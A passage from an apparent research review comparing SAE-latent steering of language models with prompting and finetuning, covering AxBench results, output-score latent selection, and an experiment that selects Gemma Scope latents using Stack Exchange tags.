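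Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues gave the supervised methods 144 generated examples for each concept, whereas the SAE method relied on the automatic description of a single latent. A latent with a wrong description could get a low score even if it consistently steered the model towards something else. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against relying on such descriptions for steering, but weaker evidence against the directions themselves.

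Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that SAEs can be used to steer models well if people select the right latents. Mueller and colleagues summarise the finding as a distinction between latents that detect a concept in the input and latents that control it in the output. For example, one latent might be active whenever a text mentions baseball but have little influence on the next word, while another might make the model more likely to write about baseball. A researcher who chooses latents by the text that activates them would tend to find the first kind. Arad and colleagues therefore give each latent an output score, based on its effect on what the model produces.

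Jørgensen and Hansen tested a selection method that combines this score with human labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for Gemma Scope latents whose activity matched a tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, latents chosen this way steered much better than AxBench had reported for SAEs, though not as well as prompting. On several forums, they came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights.

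Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler than many automatic descriptions, and the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench, by their account, used one strength for all of them. But easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because latents chosen by the new method steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both kept their original automatic descriptions.

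The output score added only a little to this improvement. Latents whose activity closely matched a human tag usually steered towards that topic even without the filter. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because a latent can correlate with a topic without affecting it. Their result suggests that the distinction between input and output latents matters less when the labels are good and the concept is a broad topic. Highly sparse SAEs did not steer noticeably better than less sparse ones.

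AxBench measures whether a response includes the target concept while staying fluent and following the instruction, so a latent that added baseball to every response and also made each one more cheerful could still get the top score. Choosing latents by their effect on the output doesn't prevent such side effects. Mueller and colleagues chose theirs by estimated effect on the final-layer probes, citing Arad and colleagues' finding, and most still changed several concepts.
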